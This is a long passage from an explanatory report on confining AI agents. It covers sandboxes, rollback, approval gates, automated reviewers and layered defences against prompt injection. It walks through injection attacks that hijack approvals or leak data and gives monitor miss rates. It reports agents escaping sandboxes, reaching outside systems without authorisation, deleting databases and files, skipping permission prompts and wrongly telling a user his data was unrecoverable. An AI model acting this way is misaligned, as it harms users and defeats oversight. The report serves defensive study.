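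The row about the website's code shows the main gap for coding agents. The developer will later publish the agent's changes, including the security hole, outside the sandbox. A sandbox also doesn't keep the project private from the company that runs the model, because the agent sends that company every file it reads.

### How developers confine coding agents in 2026

The following defaults come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and *Choose a sandbox environment*, and a post by Zed, which makes a code editor. These sources describe the products at various dates between May and November 2026.

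| Product | What the sandbox covers | Limits unless the user changes them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, on the developer's computer | Commands that the model writes | No network, and writing only in the workspace |
| Codex in the cloud | The whole task, in a container | No network after set-up, and no stored secrets |
| Claude Code, on the developer's computer | Shell commands, once the developer turns the sandbox on | Writing only in the project folder, and approval for each new domain |
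| Claude Code in the cloud | The whole session, in a virtual machine | A list of permitted domains, and the GitHub token kept outside |
| Zed | The agent's terminal and web-fetching tools | No network, and writing only in the project |

These products restrict writing more tightly than reading. As of May, commands in Claude Code's sandbox could read almost the whole computer by default, including the folders where developers usually keep keys. A developer who wants to hide those folders has to list them. Until then, the sandbox relies on its network limit to stop commands from sending the keys off the computer.

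Claude Code's built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file-editing tools and its connectors to other services run directly on the host, and ordinary permission rules govern the file tools. Anthropic therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for an agent that works unattended, and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader version of the sandbox.

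Codex and Zed also stop the agent from writing to the folder where Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, keeps its records. Zed explains that this folder can contain hooks, small programs that Git runs automatically. A confined agent could write a hook there that Git would later run outside the sandbox. Anthropic similarly warns about Claude Code's settings files, which can start programs the next time the developer opens the tool.

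Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. Cursor's sandboxed agents interrupt the user 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and about a third of requests on the platforms that support the sandbox now use it. These figures don't measure how many attacks or accidents the sandboxes prevented. Fewer prompts could still make people safer if they read the remaining ones more carefully.

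Cursor's developers noticed that agents often kept retrying the same blocked command. They changed the error message to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to suggest that the agent ask for more access. After that, agents recovered from blocked commands much more easily.

### When the isolation is missing

If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A company can change this setting so that the commands don't run at all. Otherwise, its agents may work outside a sandbox that its policy requires.

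In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the isolation was misconfigured and left the internet open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended.

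The error went undetected for months. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in those records. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

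Developers can easily overlook a missing sandbox boundary because it causes no errors, whereas they soon notice excessive blocking when their commands fail. A company can test for a missing boundary by attempting a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before each run. The sentence in the prompt about having no internet access gave no protection because it described the isolation without enforcing it.

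Not every incident of this kind is a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the three incidents disclosed in July from one the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A barrier can also fail while in place. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

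Anthropic's experience with its products suggests looking for weaknesses in the custom-built parts of a sandbox. The hypervisors and other standard components held up, while the parts that Anthropic had built around them failed, including the network filter in the Cowork case. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the developer had agreed to trust it. Customers may find it hard to check a sandbox for such weaknesses. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* but complained that sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for users to know how far to trust them.

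### Mistaken deletion and the undo button

Sandboxes also limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

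The database was on servers run by the hosting company Railway. According to Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found a token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and Railway's system carried out the deletion request because the token was valid. A sandbox could have prevented the deletion by hiding the token or blocking the connection to Railway. If the agent's job had been to manage the servers, it would have needed both a connection and some authority, and the customer would have had to rely on a narrower token, which Railway already offered.

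PocketOS's founder reported that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab replies that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway has since recovered the data. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion requested through its API, as it already did for deletions on its website, and the customer can cancel during that time. The delay protects customers from an agent's mistakes even if the agent has full permissions and no sandbox.

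Another accident shows why the means of recovery should be out of the agent's reach. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's Reddit post, since deleted, about an agent that was rebuilding a test copy of a project. In the copy, 614 folders were links to the developer's live files. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also deleted the Git history needed to restore them.

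A sandbox that allowed writing only in the test folder should have prevented this, but only if it followed each pointer to its destination before checking the location. Anthropic warns of the same problem with links in Cowork's folders. A copy of the history on another computer would have let the developer recover the files either way.

Some sandboxes let developers undo an agent's changes. With an overlay filesystem, the agent appears to edit the real files, but the system stores its changes in a separate layer, which the developer can inspect and either apply or discard. A snapshot saves the state of the sandbox at one moment so that the developer can return to it. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring files alone isn't enough, because running programs still hold the later state in memory. Restoring a whole Firecracker virtual machine takes 120 to 700 milliseconds.

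A snapshot of the sandbox doesn't include remote services. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the user restores only the sandbox, the report disappears but the changes to the database remain. Planarian therefore also prepares a compensating action for each supported remote change. For example, before the agent alters a database row, a proxy saves the old values, and a rollback writes them back. In tests on system and database administration, this added only 1% to 3% to task time. The method works only where the remote service offers an operation that reverses the change.

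The user also has to know that recovery is possible. When an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in July 2025, it wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Saved checkpoints reversed the deletion, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026).

For the office assistant, the value of a rollback depends on the action and on how soon someone notices. The company can restore the supplier's old bank account number before the next payment. After that, it can still correct the record, but it may not get the money back. IT Brew quotes Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a rollback product for agents, as warning that bank transfers and actions outside the company are harder to undo. A rollback cannot undo a leak of price agreements, because outsiders already have the information. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes saving the affected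 data before every destructive action, acknowledges that rollback has this limit and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions.

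## When does human approval stop an unsafe action?

Approval is the usual safeguard for actions that nobody can undo. An approval gate is a program outside the model that holds a tool call until a person allows or refuses it. For the office assistant, the company might let searches and drafts through but hold every outgoing email and every change to the payment records. The employee would then see the request to email the price agreements to a stranger before they were sent, and she could refuse it without knowing anything about prompt injection.

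Users can't always tell from a setting's name whether an agent will ask before acting. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, a tool marked "Needs approval" sometimes created an email draft without asking, and Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail freely.

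### What one approval permits

An approval can cover the next use of a tool or one exact call. Dongol uses two examples to show why the difference matters, again comparing an agent with a reference agent that ignores injections. In both examples, an assistant reads an email on each turn, receives the reply that its user, Alice, approves, and sends it. Its memory holds private data that it never needs to send.

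In the first example, Alice's approval permits the next email, whatever it contains:

1. An attacker's email tells the assistant to send the private data.
2. Alice approves a harmless reply, and the monitor records that the assistant may send one email.
3. Before the reply goes out, the model obeys the attacker and makes a call that sends the private data. The monitor finds an unused approval and allows the call.
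4. The assistant tries to send Alice's reply. The monitor refuses, because the injected call has used up the approval.

Alice read the message and made the right decision, but the attacker received a different message and her reply never went out.

In the second example, the monitor records the exact arguments of the approved reply and allows the injected call only if the private data is identical to that reply. Normally the two differ, so the monitor refuses the injected call and the reply goes out as planned. If they match, the injected call sends the text Alice approved one step early, and the monitor refuses the planned copy. The attacker receives the same message in both cases, but one who can time the messages may notice that it came early and learn that the private data matches the reply. This leak is small because it only confirms or rules out one text. It matters mainly for a secret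 short enough to be a whole reply, such as a PIN.

Dongol proves that approving exact calls prevents every other leak through injected emails in this example, as long as the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. The proof treats Alice's approval as a trusted input, so it assumes that she approves only what she wants to send. Real reviewers often approve things they don't want to send.

### What the reviewer sees

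A person who sees the exact arguments of a call may still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in office work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. An injected note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all what the user would expect, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break her instruction to send only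 the totals.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
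| The arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last version added no facts to the one before it, but it included a sentence explaining what the file was made from and where it would go. The difference between these two versions could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either version.

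### How many harmful requests do people catch?

The volunteers in that study had reason to be alert, because every second request was harmful. Developers who use coding agents see a very different mix of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe.

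Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify changing its product. But low stakes don't easily explain why detection fell during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. The decline fits older research on consent dialogs and browser warnings, summarised by Hossain and colleagues, which found that people get used to such messages and accept those that look like boilerplate. That research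 also found that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works.

Many users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage. Some of those users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

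People also miss problems when they aren't getting many prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Among those who got only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious raised this to 25%. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the others. The study measured what people notice while concentrating on something else. It didn't test the approval of individual tool calls, but a developer who gets an approval prompt in the middle of a job is in much the same position.

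Supervision can still help. Hossain and colleagues report that *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative websites, though it also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

### One harmful call every 50 days

Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts a day, and one call in 10,000 is harmful. On average, one harmful call will come up every 50 working days. In a year of 250 working days, about five of the 50,000 prompts will be for harmful calls. If the developer catches a share d of the harmful calls, the expected number missed is 5 × (1 − d) a year.

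| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Harmful calls missed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 4.75 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | 4.3 |
| 75.8% | Hossain and colleagues' best prompt | 1.2 |
| 89% | Claude Code's automated reviewer, on the testers' commands | 0.55 |

The rates come from different tests, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't rank the reviewers. The third rate is almost certainly too high for this developer, because it comes from people who expected trouble. Reading 200 prompts at 33 seconds each would also take the developer nearly two hours a day, or about 92 hours for every harmful call. Few companies would pay for that much reviewing, and few people would stay attentive throughout it.

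### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to hold fewer calls for approval. A sandbox removes many prompts because commands inside it can do little damage. The company can then hold only the remaining calls that are hard to reverse or that send something outside the company. The office assistant could search and write drafts freely but would need approval to email an outsider or change a bank account number.

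Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts a coding agent's actions into tiers by risk. Reading and searching need no review. Edits inside the project folder don't need it either, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions need review.

A person can also approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have found a danger. But a plan that permits a tool without fixing its arguments has the same weakness as Alice's first approval. The employee could approve the searches as a batch, but the gate would still have to hold the finished email, because she can't approve the exact wording of a reply that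 the assistant hasn't written yet.

Standing rules are another way to avoid repeated questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

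The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they had to make most of the decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second. Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons with that group are less reliable than the comparison between the first two.

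The second group's results count against the idea that fewer prompts make people stricter. That group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, seven of them for unrequested actions, and still approved nearly half of those seven. However, a session with 18 actions is too short to test fatigue. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but a traveller might well appreciate.

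### Automated reviewers

A second model can review most calls and leave only a few for a person. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026. It is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions.

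The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. An instruction planted in a file therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent can't argue for its own request. A quick first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged calls. If the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

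OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex stays in the same sandbox with the same limits, but a second agent, instead of a person, reviews requests to go beyond them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits. The user would have had to answer requests for the other 720, but the second agent reviewed them instead and approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

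The published rates of missed harmful actions vary widely with the test:

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
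| Auto-review | Synthetic injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% |

The companies ran these tests on their own products, and 17% of 52 cases is only about nine actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of auto mode, used 128 scenarios in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions. Many of them were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode doesn't send to the reviewing model. To catch those, Anthropic would have to change which actions the model reviews, because a better model still wouldn't receive them.

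Auto mode's second check interrupts people less often but misses more harmful actions. On the 52 real cases, the first check alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. With the second check, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. For the developer with 50,000 calls a year, that reduces false alarms from 17 per working day to fewer than one. If the company sent the calls still flagged after the second check to the developer, about one in 50 would be harmful, compared with one in 10,000 without the automated reviewer. A person is much more likely to stay attentive at that rate.

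In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs measured how much automated reviewers help prevent prompt injection. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with no reviewer and 5.8% with auto-review. None of the 720 attempts against the Claude models succeeded with auto mode on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer.

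Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. But the experiment with testers also favoured auto mode, which blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode had allowed.

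An automated reviewer can also make an incident worse. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relays an August report that auto mode allowed a harmful process to start and, in a few runs, then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. Trębacz and colleagues found cases where someone could mislead OpenAI's reviewer, and they warn against treating it as a security guarantee. They also don't expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises using the mode in isolated environments.

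### What only the user knows

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, doesn't necessarily give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The user can say directly what they want, but the reviewer has to infer it from a few messages.

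None of the other defences has access to that answer. In the earlier credit note example, the employee can tell that the note affects the payment she asked about but other suppliers' prices don't, so she can approve access to the contracts folder and refuse access to the price agreements. She can also approve something that no rule anticipated, such as sending an agreement to a newly appointed auditor.

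A user's approval is less useful when the decision depends on a fact she doesn't know. If an assistant asks to change a supplier's bank account number, she may well want the records up to date, but she can't tell from the digits whether the new number is genuine. If the approval prompt also shows that the number came from an email, she has a reason to call the supplier on a phone number the company already has.

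## Do several imperfect layers add up?

When an approval prompt shows where a bank account number came from, software records the origin and a person judges it. Security engineers call this kind of layering defence in depth. The second safeguard can stop an attack that gets past the first, but it adds less protection if both tend to fail on the same attacks.

### When one email fools both

Suppose the office assistant's model follows the attacker's instructions in 20 of 1,000 attack campaigns, or 2%. The company adds a monitor, a second model that reads the same emails, and it misses 100 of the 1,000 campaigns, or 10%. If the monitor also misses 10% of the 20 campaigns that succeeded against the assistant, two campaigns get past both models, and the combined failure rate is 2% × 10% = 0.2%.

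This multiplication works only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack that fools the assistant is no more likely than any other to get past the monitor. That is doubtful for two language models, which may have been trained on similar text and may be fooled by the same official-sounding notice. If all 20 campaigns that fool the assistant are among the 100 that the monitor misses, the combined rate stays at 2%, because the assistant would have resisted the 900 campaigns that the monitor catches anyway.

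The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model fails)

This formula needs the monitor's miss rate on attacks that fool the model, but the rate measured in tests usually covers all attacks. If the model's and the monitor's failures have correlation ρ, the combined rate in this example is 0.2% + 4.2% × ρ. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises it to 0.62%, about three times the rate for independent failures, and a correlation of 0.43 raises it to the full 2%.

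Independent layers also help less against attackers who can practise. At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker needs 500 tries on average. But an attacker who can test each layer separately, then combine what worked in one email, needs only about 60: 50 to fool the assistant and 10 to get past the monitor. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot used separate tricks to get past the injection classifier, the link filter and the list of permitted image sources.

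### A rule that never reads the email

Suppose the company replaces the monitor with a rule that the assistant may reply only to the supplier who wrote to it. The program that enforces the rule compares two addresses and doesn't read the supplier's message, so the message's wording can't affect the result. The rule stops the assistant from sending the price agreements to a stranger, but not from sending a rival's prices to the supplier.

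A rule therefore has no fixed miss rate to multiply by. It misses any attack that uses only permitted calls, and attackers decide how many of their attacks do. If one in ten does, the rule cuts the 2% to 0.2%. Once attackers know the rule, they can all ask for something it permits, and the rate returns to 2%. But the rule still limits the damage, because the agent can't email anything to a stranger.

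Rules also fail when they are badly written or rely on incorrect records. These failures don't depend on the wording of an email, but they can affect several layers at once. If someone enters an attacker's address in the company's list of suppliers, the sending rule will accept it, and an approval prompt that uses the same list will label the attacker a known supplier.

Claude Code's automated reviewer falls between a rule and an ordinary monitor. It is a model, but it doesn't receive the text that tools return. It can still misjudge a harmful call that looks routine.

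### Safeguards on and off

Anthropic has published some of the most direct measurements of combined defences. In February 2026 it reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, the attack success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 successes in 14 test scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios to test later models.

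The small improvement doesn't prove that the model and the safeguards failed on the same attacks. Suppose each attempt on a scenario has a 5% chance of success, and an independent safeguard blocks 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The success rate per attempt falls to 0.5%, but an attacker with 200 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Newer models have reduced successful attacks on this kind of task much more than the safeguards have. Anthropic now uses probes, which inspect what tools return and flag apparent injections before the model acts. In July, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in seven of 14 scenarios without probes and eight with them, a difference that could easily be chance. They succeeded against Opus 5 in one scenario, with or without probes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September,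 reports that attacks succeeded against that model in two scenarios, with or without probes.

Safeguards made a far greater difference for agents that use a browser. With auto mode, which adds the automated reviewer to the probes, the success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% (about 406 of 1,290 attempts) to 0.08% (one attempt). For the September version of the test, Anthropic used attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7. These attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards and in none with auto mode. An attacker who revised them to get past auto mode might do better.

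Anthropic says that the probes and the reviewer "fail independently" because one inspects incoming data and the other outgoing actions. That gives an attacker two obstacles, but both might still tend to fail on the same attacks. Anthropic's coding tests suggest that the probes' failures, at least, depend on which attacks fool the model. Gray Swan ran a stronger version of its attack program, Shade, with 200 attempts on each of 40 tasks. The last column below shows the attack success rate with probes divided by the rate without them.

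| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The last column shows that the probes removed four-fifths of the successful attacks against Opus 5 but only a fifth of those against Sonnet 5, so the share of attacks they miss depends on which model they protect. This is probably because Sonnet 5 already resists the cruder attacks, and the ones that fool it are subtle enough to also pass the probes. If so, a company with a more resistant model would gain less from adding the probes.

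The probes also did little to stop a persistent attacker. At least one attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38 of the 40 tasks without probes and in 36 with them. Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a realistic threat.

Training can sometimes compensate for a fault in another layer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could complete only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If a company's isolation failed unnoticed, Mythos 5.2 would probably be much less likely than the earlier two models to exploit the gap. However, it more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent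 Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### When one safeguard weakens another

In the test with the stronger Shade, safety classifiers meant to prevent misuse passed about 64% of requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, which was easier to deceive. One of these classifiers looks for anything that could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Every successful attack came from Opus 4.8's responses, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

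The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the models, because the classifier didn't divide the requests at random, and the texts most likely to cause harm may also be the ones that look most like hacking. On Gray Swan's benchmark of reused attacks, the fallback made no measurable difference: attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. Shade had trained on earlier Claude models, which may be why the older model did worse against it.

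Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing of the next version, Fable 5.2. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, but there should be fewer of them.

### Removing one layer at a time

Researchers can find out what a layer contributes by running an ablation study, which removes one part of a system while keeping the rest. Testing a layer alone doesn't show this. In the earlier example, the monitor stops 90% of attacks by itself, but it adds nothing if it misses every attack that fools the assistant.

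Anthropic's browser tests compare the model alone with the model plus both safeguards, so they aren't ablations in this sense. The results can't show whether the probes or the reviewer stopped a given attack. A company that wanted to drop one safeguard to save money couldn't use these results to decide which.

The tests of PACE and FlowSeal were more informative. Each of PACE's two main checks stopped every AgentDojo attack on its own, so using both added no measurable security on that benchmark, though it might help against attacks the benchmark doesn't contain. FlowSeal, by contrast, needed both its labels and the model that judges the labelled text.

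### How Google layers defences in Chrome

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google combines rules with models in its browser agent. Suppose the employee asks the agent to check a delivery date on the supplier's website, and a comment on the page tells it to open her webmail and copy out the price agreements. The attack would meet these defences:

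1. The planner, a Gemini model that chooses each step, has learned from known attacks. Chrome also uses Spotlighting to direct it to prefer the user's instructions over the page's.
2. A classifier checks the page for injections while the planner works, and can stop actions based on text it flags.
3. If the planner proposes opening the webmail, a gate decides whether that site is relevant to the employee's request.
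4. A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with her goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, the planner can try another approach, and after repeated failures it can return control to her.
5. If the planner builds a web address that contains her data, a fixed check refuses any address that isn't already public and known.
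6. The agent should ask her before it sends a message or makes a purchase. Chrome also requires confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, or signs in with a saved password.

The planner and the classifier both read the comment, so the same text could fool both. The gate and the critic don't read it, and would fail for other reasons. If the employee had also asked the agent to email the delivery date to a colleague, her webmail would be relevant and the gate would have to allow it. The critic would then have to tell the harmless email from the harmful one using only a description of the action. The critic and planner could also misunderstand her request in the same way, because Google built both on Gemini.

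The gate is meant to keep two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Data could then pass only from sites on these lists to sites where the agent may act. The browser could also keep unrelated parts of a page, such as an advertisement from another site, from reaching the planner. Google's first version, in December 2025, kept only the list of sites where the agent may act. Parker says Google still had to adjust the design to avoid unnecessary interruptions.

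Google tests the whole arrangement with automated attacks and offers outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. There are good reasons for the design, especially for separating the critic from the page, but Parker gives no attack success rates or figures for lost tasks, so nobody can say how much each part adds.

### What six national agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use several overlapping controls rather than rely on any single one. Its recommendations cover every layer of an agent system.

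| Layer | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A cryptographic identity for each agent, the fewest permissions its task needs, and a fresh check before every privileged call |
| Model | A clear ranking of instructions, adversarial training, and tests by people who try to break the system |
| Data | Injection filters on inputs, checks on what tools return, and data loss prevention adapted to agents |
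| Execution | Isolation, a list of approved tools, limits on resource use, and ways to reverse changes |
| Human approval | A person's approval for costly or irreversible actions, with designers or operators deciding when the agent must ask |
| Monitoring | Records of tool use, alerts for unusual behaviour, and several independent monitoring systems |

Some of this advice relies on the independence that the calculation assumes. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. If the agents run the same model and read the same email, three approvals may be little better than one. The agencies also recommend that agents consider how trustworthy their data sources are. An attacker could try to mislead the model about this, whereas information-flow control would leave the decision to a program.

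The agencies organise their recommendations by stage, from design to daily operation, not by importance, so a company that can afford only two of the measures this year can't tell from them which two to choose. Meta's Rule of Two at least specifies a combination of capabilities that needs supervision. The agencies come closest to setting a priority in their conclusion, where they advise putting resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency. This favours narrow permissions and rollback over a more convenient agent, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to work on labels or a sandbox next.

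Their firmest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

Under this advice, the office assistant might still look up delivery dates, but it shouldn't handle price agreements or bank account numbers. Many companies will find that too restrictive, because they often most want to automate sensitive work. The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, but leave them to decide what counts as low risk. Still, keeping the agent away from a task prevents it from failing at that task, whether or not the other layers are independent.

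### What each layer covers and costs

The next table assumes the company has set up each layer correctly. "Prevents" means the layer stops the failure in the cases its rules cover, and "limits" means it makes the failure rarer or less damaging. The false value could be an inflated refund or a new bank account number, presented as ordinary information. Where tests have measured a layer's drawbacks, the table gives the results.

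| Layer | Use of a stolen token | Injected call outside the task | False value in a call the task needs | Wrong data sent to a permitted recipient | Mistaken deletion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, with tokens tied to one machine | Prevents | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Set-up and upkeep |
| Permissions set for each task | Limits | Prevents | Limits | Limits | Limits | From almost none to about a fifth of completed tasks |
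| Model training | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Retesting after each update |
| Injection classifier | No effect | Limits | No effect | Limits | No effect | Some legitimate mail blocked |
| Rule that hides confidential files | No effect | Limits | No effect | Prevents | No effect | Labelling work, and staff must handle those files themselves |
| Egress control | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocked sites and upkeep of lists |
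| Information-flow control | No effect | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | No effect | Few lost tasks in routine work, but most in open-ended work |
| Sandbox | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | Limits | Set-up, and slower file use in some forms |
| Automated reviewer | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Extra computing, and false alarms on about 0.4% of harmless calls |
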